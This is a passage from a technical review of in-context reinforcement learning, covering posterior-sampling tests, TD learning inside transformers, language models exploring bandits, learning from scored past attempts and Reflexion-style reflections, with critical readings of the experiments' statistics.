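In *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning a Posterior Sampler?*, Chen, Du and colleagues at Purdue University (2026) tested whether networks trained in the ordinary way behave like the ideal one. They define a posterior sampler broadly, allowing any prior belief about the tasks and any fixed rule for choosing an action once the task is known. They derive two conditions that every such sampler must meet.

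For the bandits they tested, the action probabilities can depend only on the number of pulls and the total reward for each arm. These numbers are sufficient statistics, meaning that the rest of the record gives no further information about the arms. In the example above, the network must give B the same probability whether A's loss came first or last.

Under the martingale property, if the network continues the record with actions and rewards drawn from its own predictions, its probability that each arm is best must stay the same on average. In the example, the probability that B is best starts at 1/3, and B's predicted chance of winning its first pull is 1/2. The probability that B is best rises to 11/21 after a win and falls to 1/7 after a loss, which average to 1/3. If the next pull goes to A instead, A's predicted chance of a win is 2/3. The probability that B is best then becomes 2/7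 after a win and 3/7 after a loss, and the weighted average is again 1/3.

Plain DPT predicts no rewards, so it cannot continue a record by itself. Chen and colleagues therefore added two variants that predict rewards. DPT′ predicts the best arm together with its reward, and GDPT predicts the next arm and reward in a record of Thompson sampling. All three are small four-layer transformers. The researchers tested them on five-armed bandits with normally distributed rewards, five-armed bandits with rewards of 0 or 1, and ten-armed linear bandits, in which the arms share a hidden structure.

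To test whether a network's output depended only on the sufficient statistics, Chen and colleagues altered 5,000 records for each setting while preserving the totals. They either sorted the entries from lowest to highest reward or replaced each arm's rewards with others that had the same average, then checked whether the network's probabilities shifted on average. To test the martingale property, they continued a single starting record 5,000 times. The table gives the number of settings in which a network failed at the 5 per cent significance level.

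| Network | Trained to predict | Failed on sufficient statistics | Failed on martingale property |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPT | best arm | 56 of 56 | not testable |
| DPT′ | best arm and its reward | 56 of 56 | 80 of 80 |
| GDPT | next arm and reward | 56 of 56 | 78 of 80 |

These failures occurred even where the decisions were good. On bandits with normally distributed rewards, GDPT's regret and the quality of its single choices from a fixed record were both close to those of Thompson sampling, but its action probabilities still differed.

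Sensitivity to order explains only part of this. Chen and colleagues rebuilt DPT and DPT′ so that the order of the record could not affect the output. Both networks still failed when the rewards were replaced, and DPT′ still failed the martingale test.

Some of the evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. With 5,000 pairs, an average shift only a tenth as large as the typical variation between records would give a p-value of around $10^{-12}$, so the tiny p-values in the paper do not show that the shifts are large. The altered records are also unusual, because no real bandit produces rewards in ascending order and the replacement rewards vary about twice as much around an arm's average as those in training. A true posterior sampler would ignore both oddities, but a network can fail on these records and still be close to the ideal on ordinary ones.

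The martingale test avoids that problem, but it is not a fair test of DPT′. DPT′ learned to predict the reward of the best arm, so when it simulates future pulls, it generates rewards for each arm it picks as if that arm were the best. In the two-armed example, the probability that a perfect DPT′ gives arm B would drift from 1/3 to about 0.37 after one simulated pull, so it would fail the test. GDPT does not have this flaw because it trains on the rewards the player actually received. Its 78 failures on the test are the best evidence in the paper.

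The tests show that a network can match the regret of Thompson sampling without being a posterior sampler, so its mechanism can't be inferred from performance alone. Lee and colleagues' theorem still holds, because it assumes a perfect fit, which the Purdue networks evidently did not reach. DPT may still approximate posterior sampling well enough for most purposes, and the tests don't cover larger networks or tasks with several steps.

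### Value updates inside the forward pass

Posterior sampling specifies the action probabilities a network should output for a given record, but not how the network computes them. Researchers have also studied whether the layers of a transformer can carry out a known learning rule, temporal-difference (TD) learning, which Richard Sutton introduced in 1988.

TD estimates the value of a state, which is the total discounted reward an agent can expect from that state onward under a fixed policy. It moves the current estimate part of the way towards the sum of the reward that followed and the discounted estimate for the next state. Suppose the record contains a move from square X to square Y with no reward, and a move from Y to the goal with a reward of 1, which ends the episode. The discount factor is 0.9, both estimates start at 0, and each pass through the record moves an estimate halfway towards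 that sum.

| Pass | Value of Y | Value of X |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.225 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.45 |

The estimates approach 1 and 0.9, which are the correct values. X gains value without ever giving a reward, because it leads to Y.

For larger problems, each state has a list of features $x$, and its estimated value is a weighted sum of them, $x^\top w$. The learner then adjusts the weights $w$. One pass over a record of $n$ steps is

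$$w_{k+1} = w_k + \frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_{j=0}^{n-1}\big(R_{j+1}+\gamma x_{j+1}^\top w_k - x_j^\top w_k\big)\,x_j$$

where $R$ is the reward, $\gamma$ the discount factor and $\alpha$ the size of the step. The bracket is the prediction error at step $j$. These $w$ are not the weights of the transformer, which stay frozen. They are numbers that the network computes as it processes the record.

This formula has almost the same form as attention, the core operation of a transformer. Attention compares a query with each input entry to get a score, then sums the entries in proportion to their scores. If the frozen parameters make each score equal to the prediction error and make $x_j$ the quantity summed, one attention step is one TD pass. Standard attention turns the scores into positive shares that sum to 1 before summing the entries, but the proofs use linear attention, which skips this step.

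Wang, Blaser and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, proved that, with suitable parameters, each layer of such a transformer carries out one TD update. They ran a 15-layer version with the same fixed parameters on 300 random tasks with different rewards and policies, and its errors shrank as the record grew.

They also trained transformers on many random tasks, judging them only on how well they estimated values. The parameters consistently converged to ones that implement TD, although the same architecture could have implemented other methods. This goes further than Lin and colleagues' construction, which Wang and colleagues consider overly complicated. They see no evidence that training would find it. But their own proof about training covers only a single layer, and it shows that training stays at the TD parameters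 once it reaches them, not that it always reaches them.

*Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Chain of Thought* (Xie, Chandra and colleagues, May 2026) extended this result to networks that write down intermediate results and read them back. Such a network needs only one layer of linear attention. At each step it appends a new estimate $w_k$ to its input, and the next step starts from that estimate, so ten steps amount to ten TD passes over the same record.

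Xie and colleagues proved that the error shrinks by a constant factor at each step until it reaches a floor that depends on the length of the record. After that, only more experience reduces the error. They also proved that these parameters globally minimize a TD-based training loss. Training isn't guaranteed to find them, but it did in controlled experiments.

Deployed language models are far from this setting. The proofs cover only policy evaluation, which estimates how good a fixed way of acting is. Neither theorem covers the further step of choosing better actions, which Moeini and colleagues call policy improvement. TD also keeps a single estimate for each state, with no measure of uncertainty, so on its own it cannot produce the 1/3 for an untried arm.

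These proofs also assume an idealised input, a table with fixed rows for the features of each state, the features of the next state and the reward. A language model reads text instead, and has to identify which words report a reward and which action led to it. Its intermediate results are also words, whereas those of Xie and colleagues' network are lists of numbers.

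## How language models explore and use reward scores

The networks in the last two sections could learn in context because researchers had trained them on records of bandits, grid tasks and similar problems. General language models such as GPT-4 weren't trained this way. If they can still improve from a list of past actions and rewards in the prompt, any agent built on them could learn while working, without special training. To do so, a model has to try actions whose results it doesn't know yet and use the recorded rewards to choose what to do next. Researchers have tested exploration mainly with bandits, and the use of rewards mainly with puzzles, writing, coding and simulated science experiments.

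### GPT-4 as a bandit player

In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024), GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 played simple bandit games. In the main game, the best of five arms gave a reward 60 per cent of the time and the other four did so 40 per cent of the time. Most runs lasted 100 pulls. Before each pull, the prompt described the game and gave the results so far, and the model chose an arm.

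Small changes in wording can alter a language model's answers, so the researchers tested 32 prompt designs by varying five features with two options each. The prompt described the arms as either buttons or advertisements to show to users. It either hinted at the need to balance exploration against exploitation (taking the arm that looks best) or stayed neutral. The prompt gave the history as either a full list of rounds or a summary of each arm's number of pulls and average reward. The model either named one arm or gave a probability for each. It either answered at once or first wrote out its reasoning, known as chain of thought.

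With the plainest design (arms presented as buttons, no hint, a full list of past pulls, and a request for one arm without reasoning), GPT-4 had a suffix failure in more than 60 per cent of 20 runs, each 500 pulls long. In a suffix failure, the player never picks the best arm again after some early round. More pulls don't help, because a player who avoids an arm gets no new evidence about it.

The greedy rule, started with one pull of each arm, often fails in this way. The best arm loses its first pull with probability 0.4, and at least one of the other four wins its first pull with probability 0.87 (1 − 0.6⁴). If both happen, the best arm's average is stuck at 0 while the average of any arm that has won stays above 0, so the greedy rule never tries the best arm again. This happens in about 35 per cent of runs (0.4 × 0.87), and other runs fail later. In 48 per cent of the researchers' 1,000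 simulated runs of 100 pulls each, the greedy rule never chose the best arm in the second half.

The table gives some results for 100 pulls. "Spread" is five times the share of pulls that went to the least-used arm, so it is 1 if the player uses all arms equally and 0 if it never uses one of them. "Reward" is the median over the runs, on a scale where always pulling a worse arm earns 0 on average and always pulling the best arm earns 1.

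| Player | Best arm never pulled in second half | Spread | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCB | 2% | 0.18 | 0.55 |
| Thompson sampling | 1% | 0.28 | 0.47 |
| Greedy rule | 48% | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4, plainest prompt | 50% | 0.03 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4, plainest prompt but giving probabilities | 0% | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| GPT-4 with hint, summary and reasoning | 0% | 0.33 | 0.47 |

In Krishnamurthy and colleagues' 100-pull bandit experiments, the plainest prompt earned the highest reward, although half of its runs had a suffix failure, meaning that GPT-4 never pulled the best arm in the last 50 pulls. In the other runs, GPT-4 found the best arm early and almost always stuck to it, which earns a high reward over a short game. Over 500 pulls, the same prompt earned much less than UCB and Thompson sampling. Rewards over 100 pulls are so noisy, especially with only ten runs per prompt, that the researchers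 judged the prompts mainly by their failures. Asking GPT-4 for probabilities eliminated suffix failures, but the model then kept spreading its pulls over all five arms without settling on the best one.

Only one set-up avoided both faults. It combined the buttons, the hint, the summary and the reasoning with an extra reminder to reason, and it set the temperature to 0 so that the model always chose its most likely output. The researchers tried only ten of the possible GPT-4 set-ups on this bandit because the model was expensive to run. They tested GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 much more widely, and no prompt worked for either.

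Krishnamurthy and colleagues then ran the successful set-up 40 times, for 200 pulls each, and compared it with the same prompt using the full list instead of the summary. Suffix failures occurred in 3 per cent of runs with the summary (one run) and 12 per cent with the list (five runs). Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in five. The median reward was also lower with the summary, at 0.54 against 0.65. Still, it makes sense that a summary would help, because it contains the same tally that UCB uses, so the model doesn't have to count. They point out that this is not a general solution, because if there are many arms, or the best arm depends on the situation, each average rests on only a few pulls and the summary is little more useful than the list.

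### Reasoning models since 2025

The three models in that experiment, including GPT-4, date from 2023. Newer reasoning models, which are trained to write out long reasoning before they answer, play bandits better. *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, University of Toronto, 2025) tested o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 alongside older models. With two arms and fixed payouts, the models that reasoned most had regret close to UCB's over 300 pulls.

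They also used a harder bandit, in which the average payouts of four arms drift up and down over 300 pulls, so a player has to keep checking arms that used to be bad. Human players had the lowest regret. Reasoning cut the models' regret considerably, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 did better than the standard algorithms, which assume that payouts stay the same.

To find out how the players explored, Zhang and colleagues fitted a formula for the probability of choosing arm $k$ to everyone's choices:

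$$P(k) = \frac{\exp\{\beta\,[Q_k + \phi S_k + \rho I_k]\}}{\sum_i \exp\{\beta\,[Q_i + \phi S_i + \rho I_i]\}}$$

$Q_k$ is the estimated payout of the arm and $S_k$ is the uncertainty about it. $I_k$ is 1 if the player also chose the arm last time, so $\rho$ measures the tendency to repeat a choice. A low $\beta$ means fairly random choices. $\phi$ measures directed exploration, a preference for arms the player knows little about, much like the bonus in UCB.

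Suppose arm A has an estimate of 60 points and an uncertainty of 2, while arm B has an estimate of 57 and an uncertainty of 6. The average human values on the drifting bandit are roughly $\beta = 0.17$ and $\phi = 0.88$. With these values, a player without the repeating habit picks B 52 per cent of the time. With the same $\beta$, this falls to 38 per cent when $\phi = 0$ and 30 per cent when $\phi = -0.5$.

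On the two-armed bandit, reasoning raised $\phi$ towards the human level, and above it for o3-mini. On the drifting bandit, the reasoning models showed almost no directed exploration. The older versions of Gemini and DeepSeek had negative estimates even when the prompt asked for reasoning, which means these models avoided the arms that most needed checking. A separate analysis of the 300-pull game with fixed payouts found that o3-mini also reduced its exploration too quickly and committed to arms that happened to do well early. So low regret on an easy bandit doesn't show that a model explores well.

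*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) separates gathering evidence from using it. Its game has four buttons that light up red or green. One button lights up red 90 per cent of the time and the others 50 per cent. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, which earns nothing, and then names the odd one. In some rounds, up to three buttons are unavailable.

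Each button starts with a 25 per cent probability of being the odd one. If the first press of A gives red, the probability for A rises to 0.9 / (0.9 + 3 × 0.5), or 37.5 per cent. If the press gives green, the probability drops to about 6 per cent. The best strategy is to press the most likely available button every time and name the most likely button at the end, which succeeds in 67.8 per cent of games. Human players and the best model, GPT-5 mini, both succeeded in about 61 per cent.

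For each player, the researchers calculated how often a perfect reasoner would have succeeded given the same presses. This separates the losses caused by poor presses from those caused by a poor final answer. Across eight models, more reasoning reduced losses from the final answer by an average of 10.9 percentage points but losses from the presses by only 3.0, so it helped the models interpret evidence much more than it helped them choose which evidence to gather. Several models matched or beat humans on the final answer, but every model lost more than humans through its presses. With little reasoning, GPT-5 pressed buttons almost without regard to what it had already seen. Greedy play works better in this game than in a bandit, because the most likely button is always the right one to press.

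JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in longer tasks. In *Failing to Explore*, they let state-of-the-art models search three kinds of interactive environment with a limited number of steps. The models explored too little and often did much worse than simple rules that explore and then exploit. Giving them more steps helped only slightly. Regular summaries of the history improved the results, as they had for GPT-4 on bandit problems. Splitting the steps among several parallel runs also helped, although the researchers had proved that this should bring no gain on their tasks.

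Another remedy is to build exploration into the agent's structure. *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents* (2025) describes an agent in which a language model carries out the steps of posterior sampling, the multi-step version of Thompson sampling. Switching the model to DeepSeek-R1 improved every agent the researchers tried on a combination lock and on the word game Wordle. However, the best of the other agents with DeepSeek-R1 were not significantly better than the posterior-sampling agent with the weaker GPT-4o. With 20 trials on the lock and 40 on Wordle, the experiments could have missed a moderate difference.

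Unlike UCB, language models also have expectations about a bandit's arms. *Semantic Bandits* (2026) reports that the arms' names bias how a model explores and exploits. In its preliminary tests, two models with 8 billion parameters (Llama 3.1 and Qwen3) explored too little, while the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 did about as well as the 32-billion version.

### Prompting with past attempts and their scores

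Bandits test exploration in isolation, but most people use language models for tasks where the action is a whole text. Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Is Enough*, claim that reinforcement learning emerges in such tasks when the prompt simply contains past attempts with scores. Their method has only a few steps:

1. The system puts together a prompt from all earlier attempts with their rewards, the task description and a short instruction. In the first episode there are no earlier attempts.
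2. The model writes a new attempt.
3. A scoring function gives the attempt one or more numbers, which appear in the record after the word "Reward".
4. The system adds the attempt and its rewards to the record and starts again.

The instruction is either to write an answer unlike all the earlier ones (exploration) or to write the best possible answer based on the highest-scoring ones (exploitation). One version of the method alternates between the two, and another lets the model choose. The score can come from the task environment or from the same language model with a different prompt. In the second case, the system gets no outside information, and the hope is that judging an answer is easier than writing one.

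The clearest gain came on the Game of 24, in which a player must make 24 from four numbers by basic arithmetic, using each number once. For example, one solution for 3, 5, 6 and 8 is 3 × 8 × (6 − 5). GPT-4.1 wrote each solution in four steps. After each step, in a separate role, it rated how likely the remaining numbers were to reach 24, on a scale from 0 to 3. A program checked the answers but did not pass the results to the method.

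Song and colleagues compared it with two methods that use written feedback. In Self-Refine, the model comments on its own answer and revises it. In Reflexion, the model writes down lessons from failed attempts. They also compared it with best-of-N, which samples many independent answers. The table gives the share of 100 puzzles solved at least once within 50 attempts. The two methods marked with an asterisk had only one attempt.

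| Method | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Short step-by-step answer* | 6% |
| Long step-by-step answer* | 47% |
| Reflexion | 44% |
| Self-Refine | 47% |
| Best-of-N | 49% |
| Past attempts with rewards, model chooses instruction | 84% |
| Past attempts with rewards, alternating instructions | 90% |

Best-of-N scored low even though it used the program's check to pick out correct answers. Another 50 independent tries would therefore not have solved many of these puzzles, so the record of earlier attempts helped the model find new solutions.

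In the creative writing task, the model had to write four coherent paragraphs that each ended with a given sentence, and it scored its own coherence from 1 to 10. An automatic judge compared outputs in pairs, correcting for length, and preferred the method's to Reflexion's 59 per cent of the time, to Self-Refine's 86 per cent and to best-of-N's 94 per cent. When Song and colleagues ran another 50 episodes, the method kept improving, while Self-Refine levelled off and then got worse.

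In ScienceWorld, the feedback came from the environment, a text-based simulation in which an agent moves between rooms and does simple science experiments. The agent earns up to 100 points for reaching set subgoals. GPT-4.1 mini attempted all 30 tasks repeatedly, and after enough episodes the method's return was about 20 per cent higher than the comparison methods' returns. Reflexion and Self-Refine also received the environment's rewards in this test.

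On two mathematics competitions, AIME and HMMT, the gains varied more. The table shows the percentage of problems solved on each.

| Model | Competition | No feedback | Self-Refine | Reflexion | Past attempts with rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | AIME | 22.5 | 43.3 | 33.3 | 46.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | HMMT | 9.1 | 16.7 | 23.3 | 33.3 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | AIME | 66.6 | 83.3 | 70.0 | 80.0 |
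| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | HMMT | 52.0 | 56.7 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | AIME | 17.6 | 20.0 | 23.3 | 35.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | HMMT | 8.5 | 13.3 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| Phi-4 | AIME | 20.0 | 33.3 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| Phi-4 | HMMT | 5.6 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 |

Song and colleagues' method ties with at least one other method in three of these rows and loses to Self-Refine on AIME when Qwen3 reasons, although they write that it consistently beats the others. Most of the figures are multiples of 1/30, so a gap of 3.3 points is probably a single problem. The method has an advantage with Llama 4 and with Qwen3 without reasoning, but hardly any when Qwen3 already reasons at length.

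A model might improve just from seeing its earlier attempts, so Song and colleagues changed parts of the method to test whether the scores matter. Results got worse when they set all rewards to 0 or kept only the last three episodes in the record. A version that gave no rewards and only told the model to write something different from its earlier answers did much worse than the full method, even when they judged it by its best answer so far. A version that kept the rewards but always used the exploitation instruction did as well as the full method, so explicit requests to explore were unnecessary.

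An analysis of Qwen3-32B on creative writing covered 2,048 attention heads, the units that determine how much each part of the input contributes to the output. In 597 of them (29 per cent), the attention given to an earlier answer correlated significantly with its reward, compared with the 5 per cent expected by chance. Some heads attended more to high-scoring answers and others more to low-scoring ones. This suggests that the scores affect how the model processes its earlier answers, but a head's attention can change without much effect on the final answer.

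For the other, they asked the model to write abstracts of scientific papers published after its training data ended, and scored how many of the real abstract's words it reproduced. The model could not know these abstracts, so general knowledge could help only up to a point. Best-of-N and Reflexion soon stopped improving, while the method with rewards kept improving over 200 attempts. This is the paper's best evidence that a model can extract information from scores alone, but it is not quite conclusive, because longer or more varied text can also contain more of the right words.

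### Inverted, random and missing scores

Kwon and colleagues at KAIST, a South Korean university, tested the role of the scores more directly. They ran each task under five conditions: true scores, inverted scores (the test described in the first section), random scores, no scores, and no record at all. Inversion replaces a score $r$ with $r_{\max} + r_{\min} - r$, so on a scale from 0 to 1, a program that passed 90 per cent of its tests is shown with a score of 0.1 instead of 0.9.

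The researchers tested Qwen-3.5-9B on 40 tasks each from ScienceWorld and two sets of short programming problems, HumanEval+ and MBPP+. A program's score was the share of unit tests (small automatic checks of its output) that it passed. The record clearly improved performance on all three sets of tasks, as in Song and colleagues' experiments. But the curves for true, random and missing scores were almost the same, and inverted scores led to only slightly worse performance than true ones on the programming tasks.

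True rewards did not lead to statistically significantly better final scores than random or missing rewards on any of the three sets, but the uncertainty is considerable. On HumanEval+, final scores were 0.037 higher with true rewards than with missing ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −0.056 to 0.130, so an advantage of 0.1 would fit the data. Narrowing the interval to ±0.03 would take about ten times as many tasks.

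In this experiment, different scores could also lead to different attempts, which then entered the record. To rule this out, Kwon and colleagues gave six models fixed records of five attempts on 30 tasks from each programming set. They called a result reward-sensitive only if true scores beat all three alternatives (no record, random scores and inverted scores). If true scores beat only the no-record condition, they counted the improvement as independent of the reward. The table gives the number of tasks, out of 60, for each model.

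| Model | Improved regardless of reward | Reward-sensitive | No improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-4B | 8 | 2 | 50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 | 2 | 50 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 17 | 2 | 41 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 28 | 4 | 28 |
| GPT-5-nano | 35 | 2 | 23 |
| GPT-5-mini | 37 | 2 | 21 |
| Total | 133 | 14 | 213 |

More capable models made more use of the record, but not noticeably more use of the scores. True scores beat both random and inverted ones in only 14 of 147 improvements. If the scores made no difference and no two results were equal, this would happen by luck in about a third of them. Many results must therefore have been ties, for instance because the model passed every test under all conditions. The classification is stricter than it looks because it counts ties as independent of the reward, so the 14 cases are weak evidence of the size of the effect. When the record grew over time,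 about half the improvements on MBPP+ were reward-sensitive, by the researchers' own classification.

### What the model copies from its record

Kwon and colleagues also measured how strongly a score changes a model's tendency to repeat an attempt. They gave Qwen-3.5-9B ten earlier programs for a problem and computed the probability the model assigned to one of them, with and without that program in the record. Showing the worst program, even without scores, raised its log-probability by 0.416 per token, which made each token about 1.5 times as likely on average. Adding a score changed this increase by at most 0.058, or 14 per cent.

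The effect of the score looks small when compared with showing no score. The worst program gained 0.360 with its true low score and 0.474 when the score was inverted so that it appeared to be the best. This difference of 0.114 is 27 per cent of the effect of exposure. The model responds to the scores in the right direction, but a low score does not come close to cancelling the effect of having an attempt in the record.

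The programs the model wrote followed the same pattern. Without a record, 16.3 per cent of them matched one of the ten by chance. With the ten programs in the prompt but no scores, 34.3 per cent matched. About 27 per cent still matched when the researchers marked all ten as failures, and about 30 per cent when they told the model not to repeat the failures and to try a different direction. Position mattered much more than the score. The model repeated the best program in 3 per cent of its answers when that program was in its usual place, and in 13 per cent when it came last.

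These results explain why a list of failures may not lead a language model to explore. In a bandit, a loss makes UCB less likely to pull the same arm again, but in the KAIST experiments, seeing a failed program made the model more likely to write it again, whatever its score. This copying may also partly explain why summaries help in exploration tasks, since they remove the raw attempts that a model could copy. When Kwon and colleagues replaced the programs with a written reflection, the share of copies fell to about 12 per cent, lower than when the model had no record.

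They then tested which features of the attempts matter, using fixed records of ten attempts. On MBPP+, real attempts from an earlier run gave an average score of 0.245. Shuffling the lines in the middle of each program gave 0.243, and inserting a random token that broke the program gave 0.242. Attempts at a different problem gave only 0.122. The model seems to use the vocabulary and general form of the recorded attempts without needing the code to work.

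The evidence from ScienceWorld is less clear. Shuffling the order of the actions did no harm, but the agent scored −43.0 when shown attempts at a different task, about the same as the −42.2 it scored when shown real attempts at the same task. Kwon and colleagues conclude that the record has to come from the same task, but only the programming results support this. The averages are negative because the agent often made serious errors, for which the simulator imposed a large penalty, often −100. The agent may have been too weak to benefit from the information in a reward.

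### How far the two findings conflict

Both groups agree that a record of past attempts improves a language model's results, and both found that the scores have some effect. They disagree about how large that effect is, and their experiments differ in almost every way that could affect the result.

| | Song and colleagues | Kwon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main models | GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, Qwen3-32B | Qwen-3.5-9B; five others with fixed records |
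| Record in the prompt | all earlier attempts that fit, often 50 or more | ten random earlier attempts (programming), up to ten (ScienceWorld), five or ten (fixed records) |
| Instruction | explore, exploit or choose between them | solve the task again (programming), imitate high-scoring episodes (ScienceWorld) |
| Reasoning before the answer | yes in the Game of 24 | the model returns only code or a single action |
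| Control for the scores | all scores 0; no scores plus a request to be different | inverted, random or missing scores |

The size of the record may explain some of the disagreement. Song and colleagues' method got worse when the record was cut to three episodes, and most of the KAIST tests used only five or ten attempts. By the fiftieth episode on the programming tasks, a given earlier attempt had only about a one in five chance of appearing in the prompt, so the model often could not see its best attempt.

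Model size may also matter. Kwon and colleagues' main model has 9 billion parameters, close to the size at which *Semantic Bandits* found too little exploration. Kwon and colleagues tested no model known to have more than 100 billion parameters and leave open whether such models use rewards better. In the fixed-record test, though, GPT-5-mini was no more sensitive to rewards than the 4-billion-parameter Qwen.

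Reasoning could also affect how a model uses scores. In a side experiment, Kwon and colleagues let the model write a short thought before its program. With the thought, the model repeated the best program in 5.7 per cent of its answers and the worst in 1.3 per cent, compared with 3.0 and 2.5 per cent without it. This looks like a better use of the scores, but the researchers did not repeat the experiment with inverted scores, and a model that thinks first might identify the better program without using the scores. The form of the score also matters. On ScienceWorld, inverting the scores clearly worsened the results when the researchers replaced the numbers with words such as "failure" and "partial success".

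Neither of Song and colleagues' controls shows how the method would perform if only the scores were missing. Setting all scores to 0 still gives the model a reward signal, one that rates even good attempts as worthless. In the version without scores, they also changed the instruction, so the drop in performance might come from asking the model to avoid its earlier answers.

The most important difference is probably how much the task requires a model to learn from scores. A language model can often tell a good program from a bad one without a score, and its training has already given it a fairly good idea of what the solution should look like, so the score adds little. A model cannot judge the buttons in a bandit for itself, so everything it learns about them must come from the rewards. Reasoning models that come close to UCB on a two-armed bandit therefore do learn from rewards in context.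 The abstracts of unseen papers are closer to the bandit than programming problems are.

An experiment to decide between the two accounts would apply Song and colleagues' method, with the same models, long records and instructions, to tasks the model can evaluate (the Game of 24 and programs) and tasks it can't (unseen abstracts). At several points in each run, the researchers would make copies of the record with true, inverted, randomly reassigned or missing scores, and ask the model for the next attempt from each copy. Because the copies would contain identical attempts, any difference would come from the scores. The researchers would also continue the runs separately under each condition to see whether small differences add up over 50 episodes, and repeat everything with reasoning on and off.

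If reward drives the improvement, inverted scores should make the next attempt worse than missing scores do, and the gap should widen as the runs continue. If exposure drives it, the four conditions should perform about the same. Given the bandit experiments, the conditions will most likely differ on the abstracts and stay close on the programs. Both groups would then be right about the tasks they relied on most, and a model's use of reward would depend on how much it can judge without one.

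## Written reflections as memory between attempts

A reflection is a passage in which a model describes what went wrong in an attempt and what to do next time. Some agents carry little else from one attempt to the next, so what they learn is plain text that a person can read and correct. In the KAIST experiments, the language model copied its earlier programs much less when it saw a written reflection instead of the programs.

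### The original design

Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, introduced the design that most later work builds on. It has four parts:

1. The actor, a language model, attempts the task.
2. The evaluator scores the attempt. It can be a fixed rule, a comparison with the known answer, a set of unit tests or another call to a language model.
3. A reflection model reads the attempt, its score and the earlier reflections, and writes a short diagnosis with advice.
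4. The memory keeps the last one to three reflections, and the system adds them to the actor's prompt for the next attempt.

The loop repeats until the evaluator accepts an attempt or the agent runs out of tries. The reflection step is meant to solve the credit assignment problem. A "failed" signal after 30 actions doesn't show which action was at fault, but a language model often has enough general knowledge of such tasks to guess.

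### One failure and the lesson from it

Shinn and colleagues give an example from ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. The agent is in a bedroom with two desks, several shelves and six drawers, and has to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It searches the drawers, then goes to desk 1 and finds both a mug and a desk lamp. It picks up the mug and starts looking for a lamp, although it has just seen one. It tries to go to desk 1, where it already is, and nothing happens. It then goes to desk 2, which has no lamp, but writes that it has found one and tries unsuccessfully to use it.

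The only feedback is that the attempt failed. In its reflection, the model writes that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug. It also notes that the lamp was on desk 1 and plans to start there. On the second attempt, the agent goes straight to desk 1, picks up the mug, turns on the lamp and succeeds.

The diagnosis was wrong, because the successful attempt also took the mug before using the lamp. The helpful part was the note about the lamp's location, which the agent got from its own record. The note was useful only because the second attempt was in the same room, with every object in the same place.

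In another printed example, the advice was bad. The agent had to name the role in the sitcom *'Allo 'Allo!* for which an actor from the film *Grown-Ups* was best known. It chose Gorden Kaye, who was not in the film. The advice in the reflection printed with the example was to search for Gorden Kaye, but in the second attempt the agent looked up Sam Kelly, who was in both the film and the sitcom, and answered correctly. So a success after a reflection doesn't show that the reflection caused it.

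### Results and removal tests

Shinn and colleagues gave the agent up to 12 attempts at each of 134 ALFWorld tasks, and it solved 130. The same agent without reflections could also retry tasks, but its success rate stopped improving after six or seven attempts and ended 22 percentage points lower. On 100 questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, reflections raised GPT-4's accuracy from 39 to 51 per cent. In that test, the evaluator compared each answer with the correct one.

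The programming results were less uniform. For each problem, the agent wrote up to six unit tests, revised its program until the program passed them, and then submitted it. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

| Benchmark | GPT-4, one try | GPT-4 with Reflexion |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, Python | 80.1 | 91.0 |
| HumanEval, Rust | 60.0 | 68.0 |
| MBPP, Python | 80.1 | 77.1 |
| MBPP, Rust | 70.9 | 75.4 |
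| LeetCode Hard, Python | 7.5 | 15.0 |

These figures are from 2023 and are now mainly of historical interest. The drop on MBPP in Python is the most instructive. Shinn and colleagues attribute it to weak tests, since 16.3 per cent of the programs that passed the agent's own tests were wrong, compared with 1.4 per cent on HumanEval. But accepting a wrong program can't push the score below that of a single try, so, chance aside, the agent must also have replaced correct programs with wrong ones. This fits their data, in which 59 per cent of the MBPP programs that failed the agent's tests were correct.

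They also tested the system with parts removed on the 50 hardest Rust problems. GPT-4 solved 60 per cent alone, 60 per cent with tests but no reflections, and 68 per cent with both. With reflections but no tests, it solved only 52 per cent, because it could not tell when a program was already right and kept editing it. Each 8-point difference is only four problems, so the evidence that both parts matter is thin. On the Wikipedia questions, a reflection added 8 points beyond what the agent gained from seeing its latest attempt.

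The method did not help on every task or with every model. On WebShop, a simulated online store, the researchers stopped after four attempts because the agent was not improving and its reflections were not useful. StarChat-beta, a weaker model, solved 26 per cent of HumanEval with or without reflections.

### Outside checks and self-judgement

A compiler or simulator can give a model information it lacked when it wrote its answer, whereas a model that judges its own answer relies on the same knowledge that led to the error. *Self-Refine* (2023) describes a method that relies only on the model's own judgement, and its results eventually got worse in Song and colleagues' creative writing test.

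*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) compared the two sources of feedback directly. GPT-4 attempted 100 problems in each of four areas: the Game of 24, coloring the points of a graph so that no two connected points match, planning how to stack blocks (Blocksworld), and the same planning problem with disguised names. It had up to 15 rounds per problem and saw all its earlier answers with their feedback, which came from either GPT-4 itself or a program that is always right. In the last condition, the system instead repeated the original question, without any history, until the program accepted an answer. The table shows the percentage solved.

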